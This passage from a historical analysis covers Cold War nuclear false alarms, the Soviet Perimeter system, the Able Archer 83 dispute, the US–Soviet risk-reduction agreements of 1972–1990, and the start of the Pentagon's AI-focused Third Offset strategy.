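Miles concludes from such records that RYAN was a research project in 1983 and could not have driven a decision for war. A month before NATO's exercise that November, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called the project a "burdensome waste of time". Much of the board's account could still be true, because the Politburo could have received a rough score of the balance of power every month while the system for detecting an attack remained unfinished. But the Stasi papers are stronger evidence than the figures for the score, which come from informants whom outsiders cannot identify.

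### Oko and the alarm of 26 September 1983

The Oko satellites carried sensors to detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. The Soviet military connected them to its nuclear command system in 1982, and they covered all the American missile fields by 1983. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judges that Soviet and later Russian early warning could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches.

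On 26 September 1983 the system signalled incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false. In interviews many years later he said that the computer had shown five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. The usual explanation for the error is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like missile exhaust to a satellite's sensors.

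Petrov could not simply wait for radar to confirm the satellite alert. The satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning, according to Miles, and border radars would have detected the missiles only about 13 minutes before they landed. Waiting would have taken about 12 minutes, nearly half the time available.

Accounts differ on what happened next. In the popular version, published in The Conversation, Petrov broke the rules by not informing his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation. Miles, using the memoirs of the general who commanded the missile-defence forces and an interview with Petrov, writes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion at once. Miles's version has better sources. It suggests that Petrov was less alone in the decision, but his judgement was just as sound.

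Miles also argues that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged such a quick dismissal. That is possible, but they may instead have distrusted a year-old satellite system. Miles himself cites the episode as a sign that Soviet officials had limited confidence in their own technology, so the alarm is better evidence of their opinion of Oko than of Reagan.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

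American warning computers failed too. GAO found that on 9 November 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) reported a Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, officials woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* instead dates this episode to June 1980, and adds that investigators could never reproduce the 1979 failure.

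Three more alarms followed in 1980. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, traced them all to one component in NORAD's computers. The 28 May alarm lasted six seconds and the 3 June alarm about half an hour. Engineers then changed the program to recognise a repeat, but the change did not immediately catch a similar error on 6 June. During the June alarms, the crew of the president's airborne command post taxied into position for an emergency take-off. Commanders stood down because the sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

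The Americans also had a lot of practice dismissing alarms. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), officers held 1,500 to 2,000 low-level conferences a year about sensor signals in 1979 and 1980. They judged fewer than 100 a year to be a potential threat to North America.

GAO's findings about NORAD's warning computers resemble the story of the Sergeant York. GAO had warned the Air Force of serious problems and recommended a redesign, a better power supply and an exemption from using the Pentagon's standard computers. The Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway in September 1979, two months before the first major false alarm. In 1985 GAO blamed the false warnings on a faulty chip and lax test procedures, and reported that NORAD was still using incompatible computers. The United States wanted a warning system because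 of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, but much of what was wrong with the system came from poor management and a rule about standard equipment.

### Perimeter

The Perimeter system addressed the risk that an attack would leave the Soviet missiles unused by killing the few people able to authorise a launch or cutting their communications. Blair (1993) describes a command rocket that would fly for about 30 minutes, transmitting launch orders directly to the nuclear missiles below.

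The Soviet military tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a large SS-18 missile, which launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. According to P. D. Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Western satellites monitored the launch, but it seemed unexceptional at the time. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich had improved what the newspaper calls a troubled, partly automatic system.

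Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* says that if the leaders saw signs of incoming missiles, they would activate Perimeter and release part of the launch codes. A computer would then look for evidence that an attack had taken place. According to The National Interest's *Dead Hand*, losing the line to the General Staff counted as such evidence, and the command rockets would then authorise whoever was in the missile silos to fire. In Blair's account, the signal goes straight to the missiles, which leaves less for silo crews to do. Other accounts leave the last decision to officers in a deep bunker. Specialists still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, though in each of these accounts somebody had to switch it on.

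The Soviet Union had good reasons to keep people in the chain. Its leaders guarded their control of nuclear weapons closely, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence even in 1990 that they had passed it to the General Staff or to nuclear commanders. Some officials also distrusted computers. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, pointed out that American systems often reported geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks, and thought that his government should be just as sceptical of Soviet systems. The 1984 test could show that Perimeter's relay worked, but nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test whether the computer would recognise one, so people were the only safeguard for that part of the system.

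Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that their own deaths would not prevent retaliation. It could have this effect without the Americans knowing about it, but it could do little to deter an American strike because Moscow kept it secret.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise, held from 7 to 11 November, used new procedures and simulated a move through several stages of alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet forces responded with more than 36 intelligence flights, halted other air operations from 4 to 10 November, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded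 that the Soviet military was genuinely worried, although it found the depth of that worry "difficult to gauge". It wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". A 1997 CIA study also judged that the war scare of those years was closer to real fear than to propaganda.

Miles responds with Warsaw Pact records. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the exercise's script and described it as a rehearsal. Soviet signals officers listened to NATO's nuclear release network and thought they would recognise a real order. By his dating, the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would have been an unlikely time for commanders who feared an attack to stand down. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic business. Miles traces most of the case for a near-war to a single source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer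 in London who was spying for Britain. The telegram Gordievsky described has never been found.

The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. The board interviewed American and British officials but no Soviet ones. Many of Miles's witnesses were Soviet officials speaking years later, when they had reason to deny that they had panicked. Marshal Akhromeyev said in 1991 that the General Staff had not considered war imminent, but the board cites a 1984 report in which he said it was. Andropov's statements also conflict. In May 1981 he warned the KGB of a possible first strike, and in July he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Just after Able Archer, Defence Minister Ustinov warned that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for an attack (National Security Archive, 2018).

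The evidence fits a Soviet leadership that feared losing the balance of power and took precautions, but did not expect an attack that week. Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders were not close to deciding to strike first. Their precautions were still dangerous, because the other side could have misread them in turn. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces. The board thought that officers like him had acted correctly on instinct, since nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean.

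### Haste, fear and offsets

RYAN gives the clearest evidence of haste. Andropov refused its designers more time, and KGB offices were collecting signs for it years before anyone had settled which signs mattered. No one seems to have cancelled a planned test, but the KGB used the system before it was finished. Soviet forces also relied on Oko while it could still mistake sunlight for missiles, though without a published test plan no one can tell whether they skipped any trials. By contrast, Perimeter's relay passed a full trial before it went on duty, and the Soviet military did not hurry the system into service for the Pershing II's arrival in 1983.

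Rivalry explains much, but not all, of RYAN's deadlines. Miles stresses that the senior commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. KGB officers also earned praise for alarming reports but not for expressing doubt, an incentive that could have undermined the programme even if it had moved more slowly.

The case is limited evidence about offsets. NATO deployed the Pershing II to counter Soviet nuclear missiles, and the KGB began its model before Brown and Perry had launched their programmes. The three systems would probably have existed even without Assault Breaker. They show what a government may do when it believes its survival depends on a matter of minutes. That belief creates much stronger pressure than the prospect of losing tanks to a better missile. It also gives people more reason to be careful, since a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

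Any American lead that the KGB counted would lower the RYAN score. By mid-1984, KGB officers sensed that headquarters had become less worried about a surprise attack. It was now asking for information about American science that could lead to a breakthrough in weapons.

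## The agreements of 1972 to 1990 that reduced military risk

Stanislav Petrov and Leonard Perroots made good decisions in 1983 with little to guide them. Between 1972 and 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, often with their allies, agreed on rules that left less to the judgement of individual officers. Most were confidence-building measures, such as notice of military exercises or a direct line between headquarters, which lower the chance of war by mistake without necessarily limiting weapons. Two treaties near the end of the period required both sides to destroy weapons under inspection.

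### Rules for encounters at sea

The Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy in the 1960s, and Soviet and American crews began to harass each other. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes Soviet ships that disrupted exercises, pushed against other vessels and shone lights at their bridges, and notes that the Americans were also at fault. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near the aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

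Washington had already proposed talks before that crash, which accounts often treat as the starting point. The U.S. Navy's fleet instruction, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), dates the proposal to April 1968, after several incidents in the Sea of Japan. Moscow did not accept until November 1970. The negotiators needed only two rounds, and the American navy secretary and the Soviet naval commander signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

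Under the agreement, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, ships had to stay out of the way of the other side's formations, and a ship shadowing another had to keep a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots had to take care near ships, especially those launching aircraft, and could not perform aerobatics over them. Each side also had to warn sailors and airmen in advance of anything dangerous it planned to do on the high seas.

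The two navies also set up ways to signal each other and raise complaints. In 1974 they adopted a table of extra signals, which a captain introduced by sending the group "YV1". When a crew thought the other side had broken the rules, its navy could raise the matter with the other's naval attaché soon afterwards. Under the American instruction, officers should not treat these exchanges as diplomatic protests. They should provide a written chronology and film that includes part of the reporting ship, so that viewers can judge the distance. Delegations from both navies then reviewed the cases each year.

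Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations between the two governments were improving at the same time, so the agreement may not account for the whole decline. The 1973 war in the Middle East was a harder test, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. No serious incident followed.

The Incidents at Sea agreement came under greater strain in the spring of 1980. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement eight times in April around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the American navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A legal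 adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim the agreement had been broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews continued from 1981 to 1983, when relations were at their worst. After the 1983 meeting the navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped once the Americans raised them. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers in response to Soviet complaints. Lehman had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet navy, so his account is fairly good evidence that the reviews helped.

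The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement had large gaps. It covered submarines only on the surface, and *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the lack of rules for encounters between submarines to American insistence. It also did not apply in territorial waters, where Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. A book review by the Naval Historical Foundation (2018) puts the number of reportable American incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972 at more than 300.

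### Lasers, jamming and accidental border crossings

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested in 1987 that the two militaries hold similar meetings about dangerous encounters on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and used the naval agreement as its model. Military officers led the negotiations for the first time, according to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*. Crowe and his Soviet counterpart, General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement on 12 June 1989.

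The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) covers four kinds of activity when US and Soviet forces are close to each other in peacetime. The simplest is crossing a border by accident or in an emergency. The crew must keep trying to make radio contact, and must then leave or go where the other side directs.

Lasers were becoming common on the battlefield for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and they could blind people. Soldiers who intend to use a laser that could harm the other side must try to notify them first, and must follow safety measures in any case. Soldiers who think a laser is endangering them must immediately try to contact the other side and ask it to stop. The other side must then investigate and stop using the laser if it could cause harm.

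The agreement also covers interference with command and control networks, meaning actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control forces. Troops who detect harmful interference may tell the other side, which must quickly stop if it finds that it is the cause. This clause is weaker than the one on lasers, because troops have no duty to report interference and the troops under suspicion decide whether they are responsible. Jamming is hard to trace to its source, so they could easily make an honest mistake.

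Finally, the two sides could designate a "special caution area" where their forces had to stay in contact and avoid hampering each other in dangerous ways. Either side could refuse a proposed area or end an existing one. American officials cited the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war as an example of a suitable region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. They also said the agreement would not have applied when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, because the agreement covered only unintentional acts by armed forces.

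The clauses on lasers and interference came closer than anything else in this period to regulating Second Offset technology, but they did not limit the lasers and jammers either side could build or use in war.

### Notice of exercises

An army that gathers for an exercise can also attack, and Ustinov warned after Able Archer 83 that exercises and attacks were becoming hard to tell apart. The 35 countries of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe had agreed on modest confidence-building measures at Helsinki in 1975, and they strengthened them in the Stockholm Document of September 1986. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the terms of both agreements.

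| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exercise | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Invitation required from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | Announced the year before if above 40,000 troops, two years before if above 75,000 |
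| Inspection | None | On the ground or from the air, with no right of refusal |

The main innovation was inspection. A country that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay them by disputing the reasons for the request. The inspectors could stay for 48 hours, but the host could keep them out of certain sensitive sites.

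No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, so foreign inspectors could spend at most six days a year checking the western Soviet Union. The inspections' value depended on choosing the right moment, probably with the help of satellites. The rules were also weaker for exercises held without warning to the troops involved. Governments had to announce these only when they began, and had to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours.

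The notice rules also covered large forces moving into Europe, or within it, to concentrate. One Soviet answer to NATO's plan for attacking follow-on forces was to move extra divisions forward before a war. Under the rules, the Soviet Union could still do this, but it would have to announce the movement or visibly break the agreement.

### Notice of missile launches

In November 1983, American senators proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. In September 1987, the two governments agreed to set up the more modest Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These centers had a dedicated link for sending notifications, but Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* stresses that they did not replace the hotline between the two leaders and had no role in managing crises.

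The centres soon had the important job of passing on notices of missile launches. Since 1971 each side had had to announce launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. An agreement of 31 May 1988 extended this requirement to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. According to Alberque and colleagues, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay for weather does not require a new one. For a submarine launch, the notice need only give the general launch area, so the submarine can stay hidden until it fires.

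Advance notice lets warning officers check what they see on their screens against announced launches. An announced launch towards a known test range is much less frightening than an unexplained one. But notice would not have helped Petrov, whose satellites had shown missiles that did not exist. The notice requirement also did not cover a Norwegian research rocket that Russian officers mistook for an American missile in 1995. Norway had warned Russia through other channels, but the warning did not reach the radar crews.

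A 1989 agreement required each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

### Talks between generals

Soviet and American officers had mostly studied each other's plans from a distance, which led to mistakes such as the Soviet overestimate of Assault Breaker. Talking directly gave them a way to correct such mistakes.

Marshal Akhromeyev met the American chiefs of staff in Washington in December 1987 and toured American bases in July 1988, and Crowe visited the Soviet Union in June 1989. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact had declared its doctrine purely defensive and invited NATO to discuss the subject. The discussion took place in Vienna from 16 January to 5 February 1990. Senior officers of all 35 countries, including Moiseyev and the new American chairman, Colin Powell, described their doctrines, force structures, training and budgets and answered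 questions.

A general can easily call his doctrine defensive, and the Vienna seminar produced no way to prove such a claim. It probably helped most by letting officers ask how these claims fitted the forces they could see, since an army that intends only to defend has less use for bridging equipment and massed tanks near the border. The Berlin Wall had already fallen and the Warsaw Pact was coming apart when the seminar met, so it came too late to test whether such talks could have calmed the fears of 1983.

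### Destroying missiles and counting tanks

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, including every Pershing II. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases, and each side kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants.

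The ban applied to missiles regardless of their warheads, so it also removed missiles that could have delivered conventional warheads, although the negotiators were mainly concerned with nuclear ones. The Oka was the most disputed case. Soviet engineers gave its range as 400 kilometres, which would have kept it outside the treaty, but American officials thought it could fly 500 kilometres with a lighter warhead. For missiles that the treaty did not name, the longest test flight determined the range, but Gorbachev agreed to have the Oka named as a banned type. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 Okas.

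Many Soviet officers resented this concession. The Oka was quick to launch and much more accurate than the Scud, so it was one of the better weapons available for a reconnaissance-strike complex. The treaty did not affect the American army's new missile, which had a much shorter range. In 1990 it emerged that Moscow had supplied Okas to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and had not mentioned them during the negotiations. Inspectors at declared Soviet sites could not have found these missiles.

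The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, dealt with the imbalance that had led to the Second Offset. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could have more than roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its alliance's total. Because the ceilings were equal, the Warsaw Pact had to give up far more weapons than NATO, having started with far more. The treaty also provided for data exchanges and inspections, and its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

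Before signing, the Soviet Union legally moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This put the weapons much farther from Germany, so the treaty still made a surprise attack harder.

### Weapons the agreements left alone

The CFE treaty limited the number of weapons but not their quality. A tank counted as one tank with or without a new computer and a thermal sight, and a rocket launcher counted as one artillery piece whether it fired unguided rockets or the guided missile that descended from Assault Breaker. The JSTARS radar aircraft carried no weapons and did not count. An army could therefore stay within every limit and still become far better at finding and hitting targets.

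The INF treaty had a similar gap because it covered only missiles launched from land. The United States kept its sea-launched cruise missiles and fired hundreds of them at Iraq in 1991. The naval agreement also does not directly affect "the size, weaponry, or force structure" of either side, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

None of these measures required governments to test a weapon properly before fielding it. The launch notices did make long-range missile tests safer, since a government could carry them out with less fear that the other side would mistake them for an attack. Equal ceilings on tanks and artillery weakened the racing incentive by removing most of the numerical disadvantage that precision weapons were supposed to offset, but the incentive otherwise remained much the same.

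In theory, measures that only reduce the harm from accidents can encourage haste. In the earlier two-rival example, an accident does 30 units of harm, and both sides test fully when being first is worth 4. If a hotline cuts the harm to 20, both sides field early once being first is worth more than 3.6, down from 5.4, so they no longer test fully. Each then expects to lose 4 units instead of 0.6. There is no sign that this happened in the 1980s, and most of the measures concerned encounters between forces, not faulty weapons. The example does suggest that rules for handling accidents work best alongside measures that prevent them, such as independent testing.

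### Why the agreements came when they did

The INF treaty is the best evidence that Western technological pressure contributed to these agreements. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington to get rid of the Pershing II, the missile it had feared most in 1983. But the Pershing II was a nuclear missile. The evidence that conventional precision weapons also contributed comes mainly from Soviet theorists who supported Gorbachev's diplomacy as a way to gain time while industry caught up. If fear of these weapons had been the main motive, Soviet negotiators would probably have won some limit on them, although NATO did refuse their request for talks on naval forces, which carried many of the cruise missiles.

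Pressure also led the Soviet Union to leave arms talks at first. Soviet delegates walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when the new American missiles arrived in Europe. After 8 December they refused to set a date for more talks on long-range nuclear weapons.

Soviet economic trouble explains some agreements much better than others. A government spending perhaps a sixth or more of its national output on defence had good reason to want fewer tanks, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for a treaty. But notices, observers and risk reduction centres had almost no effect on spending. Economic trouble also doesn't easily explain the timing, because Soviet growth had been slowing since the mid-1970s and the main agreements came a decade later.

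Gorbachev's own choices mattered most on inspection. The Stockholm conference spent its first 18 months arguing over whether to adopt general declarations, as the Soviet side wanted, or concrete measures. The State Department's history dates the breakthrough to the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspectors on its territory. Earlier Soviet leaders had treated such inspections as legalized spying. Gorbachev also made the Oka concession, which his generals disliked. A different leader facing the same economy and rivals might well have refused both.

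Gorbachev's leadership does not account for all of these agreements. Alberque and colleagues credit him with the agreement of 8 January 1985 to resume arms talks, but Chernenko was still leader then and Gorbachev took over only in March. The two governments had also agreed to modernise the hotline in 1984. The naval agreement dates from 1972, when ships were colliding and both governments wanted to limit the cost of their rivalry. Pedrozo adds that the Soviet navy had its own motive, because a direct relationship with its American counterpart gave it prestige at home.

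The war scare of 1983 probably affected Reagan more than it affected the details of the agreements. A week after Able Archer he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them none was planned. He gave a conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984, the day before the Stockholm conference opened. The scare may have made the plans for reducing risk more urgent, but most of them were older. In September 1982 Congress asked the Pentagon for ideas on reducing nuclear risk, and that November Reagan proposed advance notice of all long-range missile tests. The decision to hold the Stockholm conference dates from September 1983.

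The agreements had different causes. Accidents led to the naval rules. The West began proposing notices in the early 1980s, and the proposals succeeded once the Soviet Union had a leader who would accept them. Economic strain and the weakening of the Warsaw Pact did more to bring about the conventional forces treaty. The Second Offset probably strengthened the Soviet interest in a calmer Europe, but there is little sign in the terms of the agreements that it was decisive.

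### What became of them

| Agreement | Later history |
|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | In force; by the count of Alberque and colleagues, the navies missed their yearly review only in 1994, 2004 and 2014 |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Replaced from 1990 by a series of Vienna Documents; Russia stopped sending its yearly data in 2023 |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Still used for launch notices |
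| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile |
| Launch notices, 1988 | In force, with no reported disruption |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | In force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters |
| Doctrine seminar, 1990 | Repeated several times by the conference's successor organisation |
| CFE treaty, 1990 | Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023; NATO members then suspended theirs |

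The launch notices have the best record. They outlasted the INF treaty and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Russia says that it has continued to send the notices. They have probably lasted because a government testing a missile wants the other side to know that it is only a test, so each side has its own reason to comply.

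In 2000 the two countries agreed to a more ambitious version, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It might have helped with a false alarm like Petrov's, because each side could have asked what the other's sensors showed. But the governments quarrelled over funding, liability and taxes, and then over American missile defence, and the centre never opened.

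The rules on exercises worked reasonably well until a government wanted to hide what its army was doing. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a large exercise, just below the 13,000 that by then required them to invite observers, and Western governments believed the true number was much higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded two weeks later. Its failure to answer was a warning, but no inspection rule could stop a deliberate attack.

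The naval agreement has also survived, with some strain. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about 30 feet of the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. The two navies nevertheless reaffirmed the agreement that June (Stars and Stripes, 2016), and their delegations met again in Moscow in May 2021. In a 2022 message, the U.S. Navy complained that its units were reporting too few incidents, which weakened its position at the yearly talks. The system depends on these reports because a delegation cannot raise an encounter that no captain has written up.

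Alberque and colleagues list 17 later agreements on incidents at sea, most of them between Moscow and a NATO member. New ones are hard to get. Vedomosti's *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов в открытом море* (2026) reported in October that Denmark had turned down a Russian proposal for an agreement covering the high seas and the airspace above them.

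## The Third Offset of 2014 and China's response

The Cold War agreements set no limit on the quality of conventional weapons, and precision weapons kept spreading after 1990. By 2014 senior American officials feared that China and Russia were catching up with the United States at finding and hitting distant targets. They launched the Third Offset to regain the lead, reusing the argument of the 1970s against a rival that could copy the technology. Chinese officers and engineers wrote openly about the American plan, so there is better evidence of how they interpreted it than of what China then did.

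### Hagel's announcement and Work's choice of AI

Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset effort at the Reagan Presidential Library in California on 15 November 2014 and issued a memorandum the same day. *The 1970s and Early 1980s* (DeBiase, 2017) quotes both. Hagel pointed to Russian and Chinese work on missiles, electronic warfare and cyber weapons. He credited the earlier offsets to new technology combined with new ways of fighting, and told the officials who buy weapons to be creative and to make development and fielding more efficient. He did not choose a technology, and in the memorandum he promised only that the Pentagon would "identify" a third offset strategy.

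His deputy, Robert Work, made the choice with the help of two studies. One was a new Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after the 1973 study that had recommended precision weapons. The other was a Defense Science Board study of autonomy, whose members told Work they believed, but could not prove, that AI had reached a turning point. In the Department of Defense's November 2015 transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work added that three Pentagon reviews had agreed 70 to 75% of the time. This agreement is weak support for the plan because offices of one department can easily share a mistake. Work himself called the plan a hypothesis that needed testing.

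Work wanted to put AI into what he called battle networks, which consist of sensors, a command system and weapons. In a 2016 speech in Brussels, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he used Britain's air defence in 1940 as an example. Radar and lookouts found the German bombers, underground command posts decided where to send fighters, and the fighters attacked. Work expected AI to speed up each step and called the result the reconnaissance-strike complex of the twenty-first century, borrowing the Soviet term.

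Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, listed five components of the new network.

| Component | Work's examples |
|---|---|
| Learning machines | Spotting early signs of an attack; countering an unfamiliar radar signal during the same flight |
| Human-machine collaboration | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which combines data from many sensors into one picture |
| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics and combat apps for infantry |
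| Human-machine combat teaming | The Apache helicopter working with the Gray Eagle drone |
| Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons | A small guided bomb that still works when an enemy jams GPS |

The Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone already worked together, and a bomb doesn't need AI to work without GPS. The Third Offset therefore combined AI with improvements the Pentagon would probably have wanted anyway.

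Work's favourite evidence for pairing people with machines was a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won against grandmasters and other machines. Chess is only loosely comparable to war, because the players see the whole board and the rules do not change. Work argued more convincingly that automated systems learn from old data while an enemy keeps changing its methods, so a person has to notice when the data no longer apply.

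In Brussels he promised that humans would always make the decision when the United States used lethal force. He made a partial exception for defence. If 60 missiles were approaching a ship or a base, nobody could sort them in time, so a person would decide to defend and the machine would carry out the defence.

### Faster machines, "even if they're bad"

A rival might not accept that rule. In *Army of None*, Scharre quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if competitors used "Terminators" that could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American military officer, called this the Terminator conundrum. In March 2016 Work said the United States might face a competitor more willing to hand authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete.

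A side that makes worse decisions can still win a battle if it makes them soon enough. In a hypothetical duel, two missile batteries find each other at the same moment, and each can fire once. One leaves the decision to a machine, which fires within seconds but picks the right target only 70% of the time. The other waits for an officer, who needs a minute and is right 95% of the time. The machine's battery wins 70% of duels and the officer's wins 28.5%, because the officer gets to fire only when the machine is wrong. Against this officer, a machine that fires first wins more often than it loses if its accuracy is above about 49%.

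This result holds only if both batteries face a real enemy. When there is no attack, firing faster has no benefit, and a mistaken shot may start a war. A machine that responded immediately to every alert would have responded to the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. Scharre described a related danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast, comparing fast weapons to automated stock trading. Trading computers act within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, and markets have sometimes crashed as a result.

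Work hypothesized that rivals would automate more because authoritarian governments distrust their own people and so prefer machines. He cited the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, which he said was going to be completely automated. Soviet thinking was more mixed, since officers who wanted automated command also urged junior commanders to improvise, and even Perimeter needed a person to switch it on. A government that fears losing control may be as wary of automated systems as it is of its officers.

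Work had better evidence about Russia than about China. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, had said that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might soon be possible. On China, Work mentioned only heavy investment in robotics and autonomy, which could fund many kinds of machines, including ones that leave the decision to a person.

Work asked how much authority to give machines, and a military could give them a lot of authority and still test them thoroughly. But under pressure, an official who accepts worse decisions for the sake of speed may also accept knowing less about how bad they are. Work seems to have seen this danger. According to Breaking Defense (2017), he warned that nobody had yet seen enough AI systems working together in one network to know how they would interact, and he considered operational testing part of the answer.

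### Experiments, money and the end of the label

Work did not ask for quick fielding. In a November 2015 interview, he said the new network would take some time to reach the troops. The Gulf War came fifteen years after the 1975 decision to pursue precision weapons, and even then only about 8% of the weapons that American forces dropped were guided. Work called the Third Offset a period of experimentation. In May 2016 he said that it had no endpoint, according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

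In December 2015 Work said not to expect $30 billion for the strategy in the 2017 budget. He predicted $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five components made sense. He made this forecast before the budget request and did not say how many years the money would cover. The Pentagon was also getting about $14 billion less for 2017 than it had hoped, and Work said he could have gone faster with more money. According to Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation*, the strategy's official launch came with the 2017 budget request, more than a year after Hagel's speech.

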